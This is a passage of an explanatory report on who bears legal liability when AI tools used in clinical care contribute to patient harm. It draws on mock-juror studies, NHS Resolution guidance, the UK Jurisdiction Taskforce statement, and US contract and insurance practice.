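Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most American malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record. The public may therefore not learn whether AI played any part in a case, or whether the doctor's insurer, the hospital or the software company paid. Published rulings don't show what share of these settlements software companies pay.

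The cases that appear may also be unrepresentative, so a lack of lawsuits doesn't show that a tool is safe. Mello argues in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) that a bad, opaque model is probably less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better, easily understood one, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. She also expects tools with a person in the loop to create more liability for hospitals and clinicians, since the error may be connected to how the person used the tool.

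### How mock jurors judge a treatment decision

With so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a study that recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read one of four versions of a case in which an AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard dose or one five times as high, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers after excluding participants who failed comprehension checks.

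*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and added 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors. German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions matter more there than a jury's would.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
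|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose advised, doctor accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| High dose advised, doctor accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| High dose advised, doctor gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose advised, doctor gave the high dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

In the 2020 survey, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.2 points whichever dose the doctor chose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.7. Three years later, people still preferred doctors who agreed with the AI, but agreement raised the rating by only 0.4 points, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.3.

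The doctor with the lowest rating in each column rejected the AI's advice, but also gave five times the usual dose without any support for it. A more ordinary override is to reject unusual advice and give standard care. Americans in 2023, the German doctors and the German public all rated that about as reasonable as following the unusual advice, which is fairly reassuring for a doctor who distrusts an odd recommendation. Only the 2020 average for the doctor who gave the high dose against the AI's advice fell below the midpoint of the scale, so in most versions people leaned towards calling the decision reasonable even though the patient was harmed.

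The public may also be more forgiving than the law towards doctors who follow AI. The *Research Handbook* explains that traditional malpractice law usually protects doctors who give standard care, whatever the AI recommended, but exposes them to liability if they depart from standard care on the AI's advice. Many mock jurors seem to think either choice can be reasonable.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

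A radiologist looks considerably worse for missing a finding that the software caught. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. Each case had five versions. One did not mention AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether jurors learned its error rate.

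In the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, compared with 50% when the AI also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI flagged it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. An AI that disagrees with the radiologist therefore seems to increase the risk of liability more than one that agrees reduces it.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to about a third. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, jurors who learned its error rate were also less likely to rule against the radiologist, according to Bettelheim. This gives hospitals a reason to ask vendors for error rates before anyone sues.

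Whether people blame the radiologist also depends on when the radiologist reads the scan. In a later experiment with 282 people, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the AI correctly flagged the brain scan and the radiologist wrongly disagreed. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. That is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment without AI, although the two experiments asked slightly different questions. The benefit may not extend to cases where the AI also misses the abnormality, according to AJMC (2026).

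Jurors may also move blame from the software to people. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault in invented accidents involving generative AI, such as data loss or a harmful weight-loss plan. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Participants moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company that deployed the system, in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. The users were not clinicians, and jurors might expect more of a doctor or trust one more. Still, the result fits Elish's account, in which the nearest person gets the blame.

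### What a doctor should make of the experiments

These results do not mean that a doctor should always follow the AI to avoid being sued. Mock jurors judge a doctor after harm has occurred, but a doctor deciding whether to override the AI also has to consider how likely harm is.

If a radiologist overrides 1,000 brain-scan alerts, each with a 1% chance of being right, about ten of the patients will have a real bleed. If all ten cases went to a jury, the percentages from Bernstein's experiment imply that the radiologist would lose about seven, compared with between five and six if no AI had been involved. The AI alert adds fewer than two lost cases per 1,000 overrides, and far fewer in practice, since most injuries never lead to a trial. Avoiding those losses would mean investigating about 990 patients without a bleed.

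Patients and insurers pay most of the cost of those investigations, so even a small legal risk may be enough to make a worried radiologist more inclined to order another scan. Bernstein's results also suggest a cheaper defence: recording a reading before seeing the AI's output, then looking again if the two disagree. A radiologist with two hundred scans to review may not have time to do this.

Experiments with mock jurors can't show how often real doctors lose in court. The mock jurors read a short description alone, without hearing opposing experts or debating with other jurors, and they rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict. Judges decide some real cases before a jury hears them, and many others settle. In England, judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury, so these experiments are weak evidence of outcomes there. The German doctors' judgments are a better comparison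 for a system that depends on expert evidence, but those doctors came from four academic hospitals and considered only one cancer case.

### Who pays in England

For NHS care, liability falls mostly on the NHS. NHS Resolution's *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, published in September 2026, confirms that its existing schemes cover negligence claims involving AI. NHS Resolution thinks patients are "far more likely" to pursue the NHS organisation that treated them than the software's developer. In hospital claims, the NHS body is the legal defendant, while NHS Resolution handles the case and meets the costs. A hospital doctor therefore usually isn't the defendant and doesn't pay the damages, even if the argument in court is about what the doctor did.

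The schemes cover staff even when they use AI in ways their organisation has not approved, as long as they are treating NHS patients in the course of their employment. They do not pay to defend a clinician against a criminal charge of gross negligence, which is a far more serious allegation than failing to notice a wrong output.

Trusts have more reason to worry about money because their contributions depend partly on past claims, so a tool that injures patients can cost a trust more in later years. NHS Resolution advises trusts to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree a clear way to recover money after a claim. A trust that chooses to carry the risk itself could take on extra liability.

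The guidance also identifies the questions likely to cause disputes: whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to use their own judgement; whether staff followed the guidance, training and regulatory approval; and whether anyone disregarded known limitations. These questions are sensible, but they leave out whether the clinician had enough time to check the AI's output.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its legal statement in draft in January 2026 and in final form on 7 July. The government supports the taskforce, and one of England's most senior judges chairs it (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Courts are therefore likely to consider the statement, though they need not follow it.

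The final statement covers a hospital's non-delegable duty to its patients in more detail than the draft. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a body that owes such a duty is likely to be liable if AI causes harm that the body had a duty to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use.

If courts agree, this could considerably weaken the liability sink argument. A patient harmed by a hidden fault might recover damages from the trust without proving that the doctor did anything wrong. But a court would still have to reconcile this with the defence of reasonable reliance that Clyde & Co expects.

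The Taskforce also sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply the rule on "material contribution" to harm from AI. Normally a patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Under this rule, the patient can sometimes succeed by showing that the carelessness materially contributed to the injury along with other causes. That could help a patient whose injury came partly from a developer's faulty update and partly from a hospital's poor monitoring.

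However, under the statement, a professional who doesn't understand a tool well enough may struggle to show that they used it with reasonable care. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen. A GP who asks an ordinary chatbot about a dose therefore can't assume that its developer will share the liability.

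### American contracts and insurance

Contracts matter more in the United States, where no national scheme covers doctors' liability. *Sampson* shows that a clause about who makes the final decision can affect a patient's claim as well as the vendor's dispute with the clinic. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate a fairer division of liability, with the developer paying for errors in the output and the hospital paying for misuse or poor deployment. In 2024, they thought hospitals were in a strong position to negotiate because many developers wanted their business and data.

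That may be less true of the largest AI companies. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI laboratories over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He said that in most states healthcare providers remain liable when they use an AI tool. He also took Doctronic's malpractice policy as a sign that more technology companies might accept some of the liability.

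Insurance is less settled. According to the *Research Handbook*, American malpractice insurers must decide whether to cover doctors who follow or reject AI recommendations, and how to defend them. In Britain, the Medical Protection Society's *New position* (2025) announced a new underwriting position on AI and robotics because use of the technology is growing. Doctors outside a state-backed scheme should therefore check whether their policy treats AI like other equipment.

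To provide more certainty, the AMA called in November 2026 for laws protecting physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. The request shows that doctors take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often courts have ordered them to pay damages.

### The costs that insurance leaves behind

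A hospital or licensing body may investigate a doctor even when someone else pays the damages or the patient never sues. These proceedings can restrict a doctor's work or end a career, and court records would not show how often AI errors lead to them.

NHS Resolution already tells organisations to keep records of which version of a tool was in use, how clinicians considered its outputs, and why they followed or overrode its recommendations. These records protect a careful clinician if a claim is made years later, but they add to the burden that Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe.

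Fear of legal trouble is common among radiologists even without AI. In *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% of the breast imaging specialists surveyed named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. All 21 clinicians in Shared CAIRE expected to be liable. Their expectation is understandable given the guidance clinicians receive, but neither the NHS schemes nor the few court decisions suggest that clinicians routinely pay for AI errors themselves.

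In interviews with ten physicians for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), several said they already take steps to reduce their legal risk, such as consulting another specialty before prescribing. Three were unsure how AI would change the ways they protect themselves, and one worried about the legal effect of recording whether a doctor accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Not all defensive habits are wasteful, since consulting a colleague can also help the patient.

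Researchers have not established how much AI adds to this. Bernstein and his colleagues worry that radiologists will order unnecessary scans because disagreeing with the software looks too risky, but their juror experiments didn't measure what radiologists order. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* came closer to practice by telling radiologists that the AI's results would be either kept in the patient's file or deleted. However, only a few radiologists at one site took part, reading 90 chest X-rays, and they knew that a mistake couldn't lead to a lawsuit. A hospital could learn more by comparing how often its radiologists order follow-up scans before and after it starts storing AI alerts in patients' records.
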